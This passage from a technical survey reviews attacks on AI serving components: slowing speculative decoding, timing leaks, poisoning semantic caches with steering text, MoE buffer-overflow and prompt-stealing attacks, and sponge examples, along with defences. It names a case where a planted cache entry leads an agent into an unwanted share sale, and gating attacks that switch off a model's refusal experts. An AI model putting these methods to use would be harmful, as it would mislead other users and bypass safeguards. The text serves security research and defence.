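Any strange text might slow a server, so an optimised suffix should be compared with a random one of the same length. Jones and colleagues found that 20 random tokens changed the number of tokens per pass by at most 0.04 on maths and summaries, so optimising the suffix matters there. On programming problems, random suffixes lowered the number by up to 0.31, and in several cases, including Speedbump-P against EAGLE-3 and Medusa, the optimised suffix was no stronger than a random one. The 12.2 per cent loss in the table is therefore partly an effect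 of adding any odd text.

ADSD's random baseline, a suffix of five random tokens, raised the time per answer by 16.0 per cent, about a quarter of the full attack's effect, and lowered accuracy from 0.821 to 0.701. These five tokens did far more harm than 20 random tokens did in Speedbump's maths test. The ADSD paper also calls this baseline a random search, so it may have picked the best of several random suffixes. Sun and colleagues report no random baseline for Mistletoe.

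### Whether the answers survive

The groups disagree about how stealthy the attack can be. Wang and colleagues report a large slowdown with almost the same accuracy. Jones and colleagues conclude that most of the slowdown comes from changing what the large model writes, so an attacker who preserves the answers loses most of the slowdown.

They reached this conclusion by adding to Speedbump a penalty, much like ADSD's, for changing the large model's predictions. On maths problems, in all but one configuration, the heaviest penalty restored 70 to 93 per cent of the lost accuracy but removed 66 to 95 per cent of the attack's effect on tokens per pass. ADSD's penalty restored a similar share of the lost accuracy while removing much less of the attack's effect. In ADSD's own test with and without the penalty, it restored 84 per cent (from 0.703 to 0.802, where 0.821 is normal) and removed only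 9 per cent of the effect on accepted tokens.

The kind of drafter may explain part of this. Speedbump's one exception was version D against a separate drafter, where the attack still cut tokens per pass by 12 to 16 per cent at every penalty. A separate drafter reads the suffix itself, so a suffix can confuse it while the large model works normally. Medusa, Hydra and EAGLE predict from the large model's hidden states, so they are harder to disturb without also disturbing the large model. ADSD's main test used a very small separate drafter. In one example, the drafter on its own answered a question about ducks' eggs with irrelevant programming code, while the full system wrote a few corrupted characters and then solved the problem.

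Placement probably matters too. Text after the marker is in effect the start of the model's own answer, and both models have to continue it directly. Speedbump's suffix sits inside a question or an article, sometimes with further instructions after it. The large model may therefore treat the suffix as part of the task, in which case any effect would most likely come from changing the answer.

The large models also differ. Qwen2.5 normally solves 82 per cent of the problems and had worked examples in its prompt, while Vicuna-13B solves 26.5 per cent and had none. A stronger model with examples can probably recover more easily from a strange opening. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each one matters is unknown.

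ADSD is also less stealthy than the accuracy figure suggests. GSM8K answers are scored on the final number, but a person would notice the corrupted opening. When Wang and colleagues used the same suffix on other tasks, the share of programming problems solved fell from 0.829 to 0.683, and a standard measure of summary quality fell from 0.227 to 0.048. With EAGLE-3 as the drafter, accuracy on maths fell from 0.638 to 0.575.

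Mistletoe provides little support for either side. Sun and colleagues say output quality is preserved, but they didn't measure whether the answers were right, and in the test where they report perplexity, it rose from 2.5 to 49.2. That is much lower than the 334 they got without any protection for the answers, but still far above normal.

Present evidence suggests that an attacker who can write the start of the model's answer can slow the server and still get correct final answers if the server uses a separate draft model. An attacker who controls only a document should expect the answers to get visibly worse. An attacker who only wants to run up the operator's costs may not care, but bad answers make the attack easier to notice.

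Jones and colleagues also ran the Mistletoe and ADSD objectives, without the penalties, using their own search and placement. On maths problems, the average before the attack was 3.70 tokens per pass. Mistletoe's objective lowered it only to 3.56 and ADSD's to 3.42, compared with 3.09 for Speedbump-P and 2.90 for Speedbump-D. One reason for the smaller drops is that the logarithm keeps rewarding the search for lowering a token's probability from, say, 0.01 to 0.0001, which doubles the surprise, even though the server would almost certainly have rejected the token anyway. The weak results also suggest that much of Mistletoe's published effect comes from optimising a new suffix for every prompt.

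### Suffixes on other models

All three searches need white-box access, so an attacker without it depends on inputs made for one system also working on another. Speedbump-P suffixes made for the separate drafter lowered tokens per pass on the six other drafting methods by an average of 1.20 on maths problems, compared with 0.73 for suffixes made for each method. They kept about 70 per cent of their effect on summaries but did little on programming problems. When moved between Vicuna-13B and Vicuna-7B, however, Speedbump-P suffixes kept only 12 to 43 per cent of their effect. Speedbump-D showed the opposite pattern, as suffixes made for the separate drafter hardly affected other drafting methods on maths and summaries but kept almost all of their effect on the other Vicuna model when it used the same drafter.

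This fits the explanation above, because Speedbump-P mostly changes what the large model writes, which makes the output harder for any drafter to predict. Speedbump-D can act on the drafter itself, and its effect doesn't transfer to other drafters.

Mistletoe's transfer results follow the same pattern. With Vicuna-13B as the large model, suffixes made for EAGLE-3 lowered Medusa's tokens per pass from 2.48 to 1.56 on a set of conversations, while suffixes made for Medusa itself lowered it only to 2.09.

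Knowing or guessing the large model is therefore more important to an attacker than knowing or guessing the drafter. Identifying the large model is realistic for applications built on popular open models. Jones and colleagues think their attack is unlikely to work against closed or unknown models unless transfer improves.

### Countermeasures

Perplexity filters, which had mixed results for routers, face an extra difficulty with ADSD because its suffix is so short. If five tokens in a 1,000-token prompt with a perplexity of 10 are replaced by tokens with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt rises only to about 10.4. Checking short stretches of text separately would be more sensitive, but it would take more compute and raise more false alarms.

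Wang and colleagues propose watching the acceptance rate instead. If it falls far below the usual level for similar prompts, the server stops drafting for that request. This works whatever the suffix looks like, but it has to allow for the wide natural variation between requests. It also helps only when drafting has become slower than ordinary decoding, and then it recovers only the difference between the two. With five drafted tokens and c = 0.05, drafting is faster as long as each pass yields more than 1.25 tokens, and most of the attacked systems above stayed well over that. Switching to ordinary decoding at 1.77 tokens per pass would give up the speedup that remained after the attack.

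A gentler response is to draft fewer tokens when acceptance falls. In the example with the slower drafter (c = 0.2), an acceptance of 0.5 made five-token drafts slightly slower than ordinary decoding. With one drafted token, each pass yields 1.5 tokens and takes 1.2 times as long, so the server is 1.25 times as fast as with ordinary decoding. Servers can already adjust the draft length, but Jones and colleagues switched this adjustment off for their separate drafter because it would have reacted to the attack. Their results for that drafter may therefore overstate the harm to a server that adapts. *AgentSpec* (2026) warns that most adaptive methods overlook differences between the requests in a batch or rely on overall acceptance statistics. A server that averages acceptance over all its users might miss one attacked request, or shorten everybody's drafts because of it.

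Accepting drafts more freely also weakens the attack. When sampling, Medusa and Hydra accept any token to which the large model assigns a high enough probability, and under this looser rule Speedbump-P's effect on tokens per pass fell from 22.4 to 18.2 per cent. But the rule doesn't preserve the large model's probabilities, so the operator would lose the guarantee that makes speculative decoding attractive in exchange for a small gain in robustness.

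None of the three groups tested a defence. They also ran no tests on a busy server, so it remains unknown how much one attacked request would slow the others in its batch.

### Timing leaks

The pattern of accepted and rejected drafts depends on the text, and an eavesdropper can see part of this pattern. A server that streams its answer sends the tokens from each pass together, so a successful draft produces a larger packet, and encryption doesn't hide the size. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, recorded these patterns for 50 medical questions and then identified which one a user had asked. On a vLLM server with EAGLE, they were right 77.6 per cent of the time when the model's answers varied little and 24 per cent when the answers varied more, compared with 2 per cent for guessing.

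In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) used packet timing to infer the contents of conversations. On open-source systems, they could identify the topic, such as medical advice or coding, with over 90 per cent precision. On the 2024 versions of ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between particular messages or infer the user's language.

These leaks occur without crafted input or extra drafting errors. Padding every packet to the same size cut the accuracy of Wei and colleagues' attack by 98 per cent but made the packets' contents 230 times larger. Sending the tokens from several passes together adds no data, but it lowered the accuracy by at most half and makes the answer arrive in larger, less frequent pieces.

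## Shared caches and expert layers, where one user's input changes another's answer

In two parts of a language-model service, one user's request can change the text another user receives, whereas an attacker who misleads a drafter can delay other users' answers but can't change them. The two parts are the semantic cache, which reuses stored answers for similar questions, and the mixture-of-experts layer inside many large models, where tokens from different users' requests may compete for limited space.

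### How a semantic cache finds a match

A semantic cache sits in front of a language model and stores past questions with their answers. An embedding model, a network trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, turns each new question into a vector. The cache compares this vector with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

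The similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are about 37 degrees apart and have a similarity of 0.8. If the best match's similarity reaches a threshold τ, the cache returns the stored answer without running the language model. Otherwise the model writes an answer, and the cache stores it with the new question.

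*When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes GPTCache, the largest open-source semantic cache, and the versions that AWS, Azure and Alibaba offer to companies building applications. GPTCache picks the five nearest stored questions, scores them again with a second model, and by default requires a similarity of at least 0.8. AWS uses a threshold of 0.75 and Azure 0.8. Users of the same application share a cache because one person rarely asks the same thing twice.

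Such caches return wrong answers even when nobody attacks them. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) measured the hit rate (the share of queries answered from the cache) and the error rate on two sets of ordinary queries.

| Threshold | Chatbot prompts: hit rate | Chatbot prompts: error rate | Search queries: hit rate | Search queries: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
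| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.16% | 28.1% | 4.66% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.68% | 10.9% | 1.37% |

Search queries are short and full of keywords, so different ones are easy to confuse. A strict threshold removes most of the errors but also most of the savings.

Some caches adjust their decisions to keep errors within a chosen budget. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) describes a guarantee that errors stay within this budget if the queries are independent draws from one distribution. An attacker who chooses queries breaks that condition, just as hostile queries break the accuracy guarantee of a learned Bloom filter.

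### Why similarity invites collisions

The non-learned baseline is a cache that hashes the text of each question and reuses an answer only when the hashes are identical. Changing one bit of the input to a cryptographic hash flips each bit of the output with a probability of about one half, which is called the avalanche effect. Two nearly identical questions therefore get unrelated hashes, and an attacker looking for a collision can't tell how close a guess was. With SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash, finding any colliding pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

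An embedding model has to give similar questions similar keys. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, call these keys fuzzy hashes and argue that the closeness needed for cache hits conflicts with collision resistance. Each change to the attacker's text moves its vector a little, and the attacker can measure whether it moved towards the target, which is the feedback a gradient-guided search needs.

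They also prove a lower bound on errors. Let h be the probability that a query matches a certain stored entry, and v the probability that the entry's answer would be correct for the query. Then

share of hits that are wrong ≥ 1 − v/h

If a cached answer is correct for 2 per cent of queries and the cache returns it for 2.5 per cent, at least a fifth of those hits are wrong. The proof relies only on counting queries, and the bound falls to zero once the cache is strict enough, so it doesn't show that every semantic cache is open to attack.

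Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, give a more direct reason. Adding a condition to a question can change the correct answer while barely changing the question's vector. If a question that needs a different answer is at least as close to the stored question as a paraphrase is, no threshold can accept the paraphrase and reject the other question. The comparison also ignores the stored answer. If a cache has stored "the Matterhorn" as the answer to a question about the tallest mountain in the Alps, the next person to ask that question gets the wrong answer even though the questions match perfectly.

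Exact matching is safe only with a strong hash. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied vLLM's prefix cache, which stores intermediate results for the beginnings of prompts and then used Python's built-in hash function. In about 30 minutes on two processor cores, for about $0.05, they found a collision that let a planted system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) replace the real one. vLLM has since added random values to the hash and made SHA-256 an option, which adds only 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token. A strong hash would not work for a semantic cache, because it would give similar questions unrelated keys and the cache could no longer match them.

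### How a planted answer reaches other users

An attack on a semantic cache needs only the access of an ordinary user.

1. The attacker chooses a question that other people are likely to ask, for instance about a topic in the news.
2. The attacker sends a query that is close to this question in the embedding model's vector space but also contains text that leads the language model to give the answer the attacker wants.
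3. The language model answers, and the cache stores the answer under the vector of the attacker's query.
4. Another user asks the original question. If the attacker's query is the best match and passes the threshold, that user receives the planted answer.

Security researchers call this cache poisoning, but it is an inference-time attack as defined earlier, because the embedding model's parameters never change.

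Wu, Wang and colleagues tested a simple black-box version in which the attacker repeats the target question and adds the steering text. They wrote that text in three styles and made 500 attempts for each, with 1,000 other queries in the cache. The attack succeeded 76 to 87 per cent of the time on AWS, 77 to 93 per cent on Alibaba, 85 to 91 per cent on Azure and 78 to 94 per cent on GPTCache. When the attacker had white-box access to GPTCache's embedding models and used it to optimise the cache entries, the attack succeeded 86 to 98 per cent of the time. But the optimised entries matched only 70 per cent of paraphrases of the target question, compared with 95.7 per cent for the simple ones, because optimisation fits an entry to one exact wording.

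The researchers ran the cloud tests on applications they had set up themselves. The tests show that the services' caching software is vulnerable, but not how long a planted answer would survive on a busy public chatbot, where an honest user's cached question may match better or new entries may push the planted one out. Alibaba's default setting deletes entries after ten seconds, so an attacker would have to resend the query about 8,600 times a day, which Wu, Wang and colleagues estimate would cost about $0.90. Alibaba confirmed the risk and promised a warning in its documentation, while AWS and Azure said they were investigating.

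CacheAttack, the method of Zhang, Liu and colleagues, doesn't need the target question in the attacker's query. It starts from a malicious instruction x on another subject and searches for a suffix s that minimises

1 − cos(E(x + s), E(v)) + λ × perplexity(x + s)

where v is the victim's question, E is the embedding model and λ sets how much the search favours natural-looking text. The search uses a public embedding model as a substitute for the real one. To check a suffix on the real cache, the attacker plants the query, asks the victim's question and times the response, since a stored answer comes back faster than a new one. (The same difference can reveal that somebody else has asked a similar question.) Each check leaves an entry that has to expire before the next, so the more practical version of CacheAttack tests candidates on a local copy first.

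In a test with 50 ordinary questions, this version made 83.1 per cent of them match a planted entry in GPTCache, and 77.1 per cent returned the malicious content. A genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients, produced matches for 36.2 per cent. On AWS and Azure, CacheAttack's hit rates were 78.2 and 86.7 per cent. Transfer rates between four public embedding models ranged from 50 to 87 per cent, compared with 92 to 94 per cent when the attacker optimised against the same model the cache used. Replacing the language model behind the cache made little difference, as expected for an attack on the embedding model.

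An attacker can often guess the subject of a question but not its wording. Wu, Ying and colleagues took 100 messages about cancelling a subscription from a customer-service dataset and planted cache entries based on generated variants of that request. At GPTCache's default threshold, an average of 66 per cent of the messages matched a planted entry. Generating 500 variants cost $0.75. The hit rate dropped sharply as the threshold rose above 0.75, whereas the attack by Wu, Wang and colleagues on known questions kept working up to 0.95. The two studies used different embedding models, but much of the gap is probably because an attacker who knows the question can copy its wording. A stricter threshold therefore helps mainly against attackers who have to guess the wording.

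If a software agent uses the cache, an attack can cause harmful actions as well as false statements. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that an agent chose the right tool in 93.2 per cent of tasks normally but in only 8.7 per cent under attack. (Their formula defines the 8.7 per cent as the attacker's success rate, but only the reading given here fits their hit rate of 90.6 per cent.) In a staged example, a user asked a trading agent about market news, and the agent retrieved a planted entry and placed an order to sell 5,000 shares.

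### Checking a stored answer before reuse

Adding a secret string to every question before embedding it makes the attacker's substitute model less accurate. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' tests, a random string of five tokens lowered the attack's hit rate on the semantic cache by 9.5 to 21 percentage points. Secret keys protect classical Bloom filters much better, because those filters don't have to map similar items to similar values.

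Filters that examine only the incoming query also do badly. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that only about 22 per cent of the queries flagged by a perplexity filter were attacks. They proposed instead measuring the perplexity of the stored answer given the new user's question, since a planted answer often doesn't follow naturally from the question. This method scored between 0.80 and 0.92 on F1, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms on which 1 is perfect. It works less well for open-ended questions, such as which product to buy, where a planted recommendation sounds as natural as a genuine one.

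A second language model can review every cache hit. In Wu, Ying and colleagues' test, this filter lowered the share of messages that received a planted entry from 66 to 27 per cent, and GPTCache has accepted the filter into its code. The review adds 0.2 to 3 seconds before the first token, which uses up some of the time the cache saves.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaCache*, reduce this overhead by having a small model draft only the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer when a question matches a stored one. The cache returns the stored answer only if its beginning is similar enough to the draft. The attacks they tested almost never got past this check, and the cache kept over 90 per cent of its ordinary hits. They also prove that the check catches attacks with high probability if the planted answer differs substantially from the legitimate one and the difference appears in the opening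 tokens. An answer whose only error is a wrong number near the end might meet neither condition.

The defence of Zhang, Yao and colleagues relies on how attackers build their queries. Such a query usually combines a rewording of the target question with extra text that produces the false answer. Removing the extra text should therefore bring the query closer to the real user's question. If k is the stored query and q the new question, the defence calculates

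deletion gain = (largest cos(E(s), E(q)) over shortened versions s of k) − cos(E(k), E(q))

Suppose deleting the last sentence of the stored query raises its similarity to the new question from 0.86 to 0.95. This increase is suspicious because shortening an honest paraphrase normally lowers the similarity. Deleting a harmless request for a brief answer can also raise it, so a second check tests whether the deleted text seems to have influenced the stored answer.

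This blocked 82.0 to 98.2 per cent of planted entries at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, and added at most 0.11 milliseconds per cache hit. Zhang, Yao and colleagues also tried five attacks designed to evade the defence, and the queries that got past it rarely produced the malicious answer. However, they assume that the language model answers every plain rewording of the target question correctly. If some rewording already produces a false answer, an attacker can plant that answer without adding any text for the defence to delete.

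Giving each user a separate cache stops planted answers from reaching other people, but it gives up the reuse between users that provides most of the savings.

### How tokens compete for an expert

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A gate, which is itself a small trained network, scores the experts for every token, and the k experts with the highest scores process it. For a token with representation z, the layer computes

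g₁(z)e₁(z) + g₂(z)e₂(z) + … + gₙ(z)eₙ(z)

where eᵢ(z) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(z) is the weight from the gate, which is zero for experts that the token doesn't use. Mixtral-8×7B, a popular open model, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters are active at a time. The routers described earlier choose between separate models once per request, whereas a gate chooses again for each token in each such layer.

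If too many tokens in a batch of users' requests go to one expert, the others sit idle, so many implementations limit how many tokens an expert may take. For B requests of T tokens each and n experts, the limit is

capacity = k × C × B × T / n

where C is a slack factor. At C = 1, the experts have just enough room if the tokens spread evenly.

Suppose a batch contains two requests of four tokens each, and the layer has two experts, uses one per token and has C = 1. Each expert can take at most 1 × 1 × 2 × 4 / 2 = 4 tokens. The attacker's request comes first in the batch, and the gate assigns all four of its tokens to expert 1. The gate also assigns the victim's first token to expert 1, but the expert is already full, so the layer drops the token. A dropped token skips the expert and passes to the next layer unchanged, though some designs send it to another expert instead. Later layers then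 work from different numbers, and the victim's answer may change. If the attacker's tokens had gone to expert 2, expert 1 would have processed the victim's token. With C = 2, each expert could take all eight tokens, and the layer would never drop any.

The gate works correctly in this example, sending each token to the expert it was trained to choose. The harm comes from the capacity limit, and tokens would still compete under that limit if a fixed rule assigned them to experts. In a model without experts, one user's text has essentially no effect on another user's answer.

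### Two small demonstrations from 2024

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona of Google DeepMind showed in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) that an attacker could exploit this competition. They attacked a 12-token prompt asking Mixtral for 1 + 1. The attacker controlled the other seven requests in the batch, always placed the victim's request last, and could see the model's probability for each possible next token. Mixtral normally has no capacity limit and isn't vulnerable, so the researchers added a limit of 38 tokens per expert for a batch of 96 tokens.

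The attack changed random tokens in the seven requests and kept the changes that made the correct answer less likely. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens filled one expert and displaced the victim's only token there. The model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1. A small disturbance was enough because the model had originally given 2 a probability of only 25.9 per cent and 1 about 20 per cent. The same batch also changed the answer to one of two other sums.

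The attack worked when each expert could take 20 or 40 per cent of the batch. It failed when each could take 50 per cent or more, and when the victim's request came first. Shuffling the batch, increasing the capacity and choosing experts partly at random each stopped it. But Hayes and colleagues expect their random search to be very inefficient, so these results don't show that the measures would stop a stronger attack. They describe the work as a proof of concept in a toy setting and leave open whether deployed models are at risk.

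*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) then showed how to use the competition to read another user's prompt. The attack applies to expert-choice routing, in which each expert takes the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. Suppose an expert has four places and the attacker fills three with high-scoring tokens. The victim's next secret token and the attacker's guess compete for the fourth. If the victim's token scores 0.6 and the guess 0.5, the victim's token gets the place whatever the order of the batch. If the guess is correct and follows the same text, both tokens score exactly 0.6, and the place goes to whichever comes first. The attacker therefore sends the batch twice, reversing the order the second time. If the guess gets the place in only one run, it is correct, and the attacker moves on to the next token.

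The method recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words, using about 100 queries per letter. But the attacker needed a copy of the model, control over the order of the batch, and the victim's prompt in the same batch every time. The test used only the first two layers of Mixtral, changed to use expert-choice routing, with values rounded to create exact ties. The attacker guessed from 27 characters instead of the model's 32,000 tokens, and also had to work out which experts had processed each guess by trying every combination on the local copy. With two layers of eight experts there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations, but with 32 layers there would be 2²⁵⁶. Yona and colleagues call the attack infeasible against real systems in this form, though they suggest several ways to make it more efficient.

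Neither study tested a commercial service. Hayes and colleagues say that many mixture-of-experts models use capacity limits and assign tokens in batch order, but they don't name a service that does this with batches that mix different users' requests.

### Overload without dropped tokens

Removing the capacity limit prevents the layer from dropping tokens, but an uneven load can then delay the server. Large models often spread their experts over several processors, and the layer can't finish until the busiest processor does. *RepetitionCurse* (2025) describes an attack that exploits this with highly repetitive prompts, whose tokens go to the same few experts.

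Suppose a batch has 400 tokens, and each token uses two of eight experts, each on its own processor. If the tokens spread evenly, every expert processes 100. If a quarter of the tokens are the attacker's and all go to the same two experts, those experts process 175 each, 100 from the attacker and 75 from everyone else. The layer then takes up to 1.75 times as long for every user in the batch. In a model that uses 8 of 256 experts per token, the same share of tokens from the attacker would raise the load on the busiest experts to 8.75 times normal.

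If the overloaded experts share a processor, the operator can move them to separate processors. *RepetitionCurse* reports that this works for models with a moderate number of experts, but not for models that use a very small share of their experts per token or spread them over many processors. The repetitive prompts are hard to filter. Their perplexity is unusually low (about 2 for 50 tokens, compared with 12 for program code and 76 for ordinary text), but a threshold strict enough to catch them would also reject legitimate requests to complete code or produce structured data.

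Lotfi and colleagues mention other recent attacks, which use the gate to suppress the experts a model relies on to refuse harmful requests. These attacks change the attacker's own answer, not another user's. An operator who monitors only outputs may not see that the routing has changed.

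## What the cases share and how they differ from classical adversarial examples

In all seven kinds of component, a user's request feeds a prediction that the user normally doesn't see, and the system acts on that prediction. The table compares them, with separate rows for semantic caches and expert layers because the attacks on those two work so differently. The last column gives a judgment of how well the experiments support the claim that an attack would work on a system in ordinary use.

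| Component | What the attacker controls | What the model predicts | Who is harmed | Answer or cost | Access assumed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned index | Keys to look up or insert | Where a record lies | Everyone who shares the index | Cost: memory and time | Permission to insert | Strong for insertions into ALEX, slight for lookups |
| Learned Bloom filter | Items to test | Whether an item is in the set | Whoever relies on the filter | Answer, or cost in a key-value store | Queries, or a similar model | Moderate: clear theory, small tests |
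| Query optimiser or cost predictor | Query text, sometimes rows | Row counts or running time | Often the attacker's own queries, others through shared load | Cost | From ordinary queries to detailed knowledge of the data | Weak for crafted queries, stronger for changed data and leakage |
| Scheduler | Prompt text or reported job size | Job length | Users whose jobs the attacker overtakes | Cost: priority | White-box | Moderate: the prediction is easy to fool, the gain in tests is small |
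| Router | Prompt text | Which model a question needs | The application that pays for the models | Cost, and the answer may improve | White-box, transfer or about 120 queries | Strong, including commercial routers |
| Drafter in speculative decoding | Prompt or document text | The next few tokens | The operator, possibly other users | Cost, though answers often suffer too | White-box to the large model | Moderate: three groups, no busy server |
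| Semantic cache | Question text | Whether two questions match | Later users with a similar question | Answer | Ordinary queries | Strong on test deployments |
| Expert layer | Other requests in the batch | Which experts suit a token | Other users in the batch | Answer if the layer drops tokens, otherwise cost | White-box and control of the batch, to change answers | Weak for changed answers |

The evidence is strongest for the attacks that require the least access. Anyone who can send the right kind of request can attack ALEX, a router or a semantic cache, so researchers could test those attacks on unmodified software or commercial services. The attacks on language-model schedulers and drafters require access to a model's parameters, and researchers ran them on their own machines. One of these tests used 25 requests, and another ran a single request at a time.

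### The same search with a different target

An adversarial example maximises the model's loss within a bound ε on the change to the input. An attack on a learned component solves something closer to

maximise H(D(f(φ(u)))) over all requests u that the system accepts

Here u is the system input, φ turns it into the model input, f is the model, D turns the prediction into a decision, and H is the resulting harm, measured in seconds, bytes, money or queue positions. For a router, φ splits the text into tokens, f computes the score, D compares the score with the threshold, and H is the price of the selected model.

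D is often a step function, so a change in the prediction that crosses no threshold has no effect. The gradient of the harm is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives a search no direction. Attackers instead optimise f, such as the router's score or the predicted length, and rely on the decision changing as a result. This is why the search often looks the same as for adversarial examples, and attackers have even used greedy coordinate gradient against schedulers and drafters.

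This is also why a large effect on the prediction is weak evidence of harm. JIL greatly reduced the predicted length, but the scheduling gain was small.

Unlike classical adversarial examples, these attacks don't have to keep the perturbation within a bound ε, but they may have to leave the visible answer unchanged, as in arbitrage against a router.

That requirement is easiest to meet when the attacked model is separate from the model that answers, as a router is, and hardest when the attacked model reads the answering model's hidden states, as most of the drafters do.

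Rerouting could also help attackers with ordinary adversarial examples. Shafran and colleagues give the example of a system that detects harmful content by combining models tuned to different kinds of harm. An attacker who steers the text away from the appropriate model would have a better chance of getting it past the system, though Shafran and colleagues did not test this.

### Sponge examples

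Attacks that target a model's time and energy use instead of its accuracy are older than most of the attacks above. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) noted in *Sponge Examples* that a neural network can use very different amounts of time and energy on two inputs of the same length. Their example is the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia", which a common English vocabulary splits into four tokens. With one letter mistyped, it becomes seven tokens, and a string of the same length that alternates letters and slashes becomes 16. In a translation system, a strange input can also lead to a very long output, and every output token requires another pass through the network.

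A genetic algorithm searches for inputs that take a lot of time or energy to process. It starts with a pool of random sentences, measures the time or energy each one takes, and keeps the highest tenth. It then joins the left part of one remaining sentence to the right part of another, changes some words at random, and repeats. The black-box version needs only these measurements.

One English-to-German translation model used 28 times as much energy on sponge examples as on natural sentences of the same length, compared with 1.55 times for random strings. Image classifiers used only 1 to 3 per cent more, because they do nearly the same arithmetic for every picture.

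The best-known result concerns Microsoft's Azure translation service, where a 50-character input raised the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The six-second response is striking, but the often-quoted factor of 6,000 depends on a doubtful baseline, because 1 millisecond is very short for a request over a network. *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) puts the round trip to a nearby cloud server at about 11 milliseconds.

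A sponge example makes the model do more work, and a system that measured the work correctly would detect the increase. Dai and colleagues point out that JIL instead leaves the work roughly unchanged and makes the scheduler underestimate it. The two aims could conflict, because a request predicted to be long goes to the back of the queue.

### Early exits

Hong and colleagues' work is the closer forerunner because they attacked a decision inside the network. A multi-exit network has small classifiers attached to its intermediate layers. If a classifier is confident enough about an image, the network skips the remaining layers. The researchers measured how well a network uses its exits on a scale from 0, when every image goes through all the layers, to nearly 1, when most images exit very early.

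Ordinary adversarial examples did not slow these early-exit networks. On a network based on MobileNet, two standard attacks lowered accuracy from 87 per cent to 3 and 12 per cent but raised the exit score, which is higher when the network stops earlier, from 0.83 to 0.93 and 0.89. The attacks made the early classifiers confident in a wrong label, so the network stopped sooner.

The DeepSloth attack uses the same optimisation with a different goal. It pushes every exit towards equal probabilities for all labels, so that no classifier is confident. The basic version lowered the exit score to 0.01 and also ruined accuracy. On another network, a version that slightly favoured the correct label kept accuracy at 81 per cent, down from 88, with an exit score of 0.02. An attacker can therefore choose to make a network slow, wrong, or both.

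One of the DeepSloth tests closely resembles a router. A small device runs the first part of a network and sends an image to the cloud only if the confidence of that part's prediction is low. On one dataset, it normally sent 5 per cent of the images, but under attack it sent 96 per cent, which raised the average delay from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds. Unlike most of the attacks on learned components, DeepSloth used a small ε, because its assumed attacker alters someone else's pictures, for instance through a compromised camera, and doesn't want anyone to notice.

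In *Energy-Latency Attacks*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) list 19 such inference-time attacks on image classifiers, object detectors, translators and speech recognisers. They note that many attacks on accuracy can be adapted by changing the objective, but that the attacker has to understand the victim's processing steps in detail. Only three of the 19 include a black-box version, though six of the white-box attacks transfer to other models. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) extends sponge examples to spiking networks, whose neurons communicate by brief pulses, and tests both input-specific and universal sponges.

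### Three obstacles for the attacker

*Learned Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), the preprint that presents the framework from the opening section, names three obstacles that attackers of public prediction services don't usually face. The attacker doesn't see the model's decision, controls the model's input only indirectly, and has limited influence on the training data. Most of the attacks in the table appeared later, so they test how much protection each obstacle gives.

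An attacker on a public classifier sees at least the label, and can use many labels to estimate gradients or train a substitute model. Schuster and colleagues argue that these methods don't carry over directly when the system hides its predictions. Some systems do reveal the decision. A learned Bloom filter returns it as the answer, and routing services commonly disclose the chosen model.

Most later attacks on components whose decisions stay hidden have assumed that the attacker has the model's parameters. That assumption is reasonable for a popular open model but less so for a length probe that an operator has trained privately. Other attacks relied on transfer, as Shafran and colleagues did with commercial routers. Hiding the decision therefore prevents an attacker from copying a model through its outputs, but not from guessing what a similar model would do.

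It still matters for private systems such as GPT-5's web interface, where the evidence that suffixes changed the route was only indirect.

**Indirect control of the model input.** Indirect control is a real obstacle to attacking Bao, whose network receives only the optimiser's plans. It is a much weaker obstacle for language-model components. A router receives the user's text almost directly. JIL's target takes hidden states from layer 11 as input, but an attacker with the parameters can calculate gradients through the preceding layers, which adds little beyond some computing time. In ALEX, the key that a user inserts is itself the model input.

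**Limited influence on training data.** Most research on poisoning lets the attacker attach false labels to training examples. An attacker can't do this in a system like Bao, where the label is a running time that the database measures itself. But true labels can also do damage. Schuster and colleagues remark that running the same query often enough would fill Bao's training set and remove the entire benefit of learning, which they considered too obvious to test. PACE, the later attack on estimators that learn from their users' queries, worked without false labels. Being unable to falsify labels doesn't limit a pure inference-time attack, which leaves the training data unchanged.

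### When response time can serve as feedback

An attacker who can't see a decision may be able to measure how long it takes. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) separates attacks that aim to increase latency from those that only observe it. It cites a method that crafts ordinary adversarial examples using only the network's processing time, which is linked to the number of active neurons. Carlini and Nasr compare timing attacks on language models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends a series of database queries and deduces hidden data from subtle differences in the responses.

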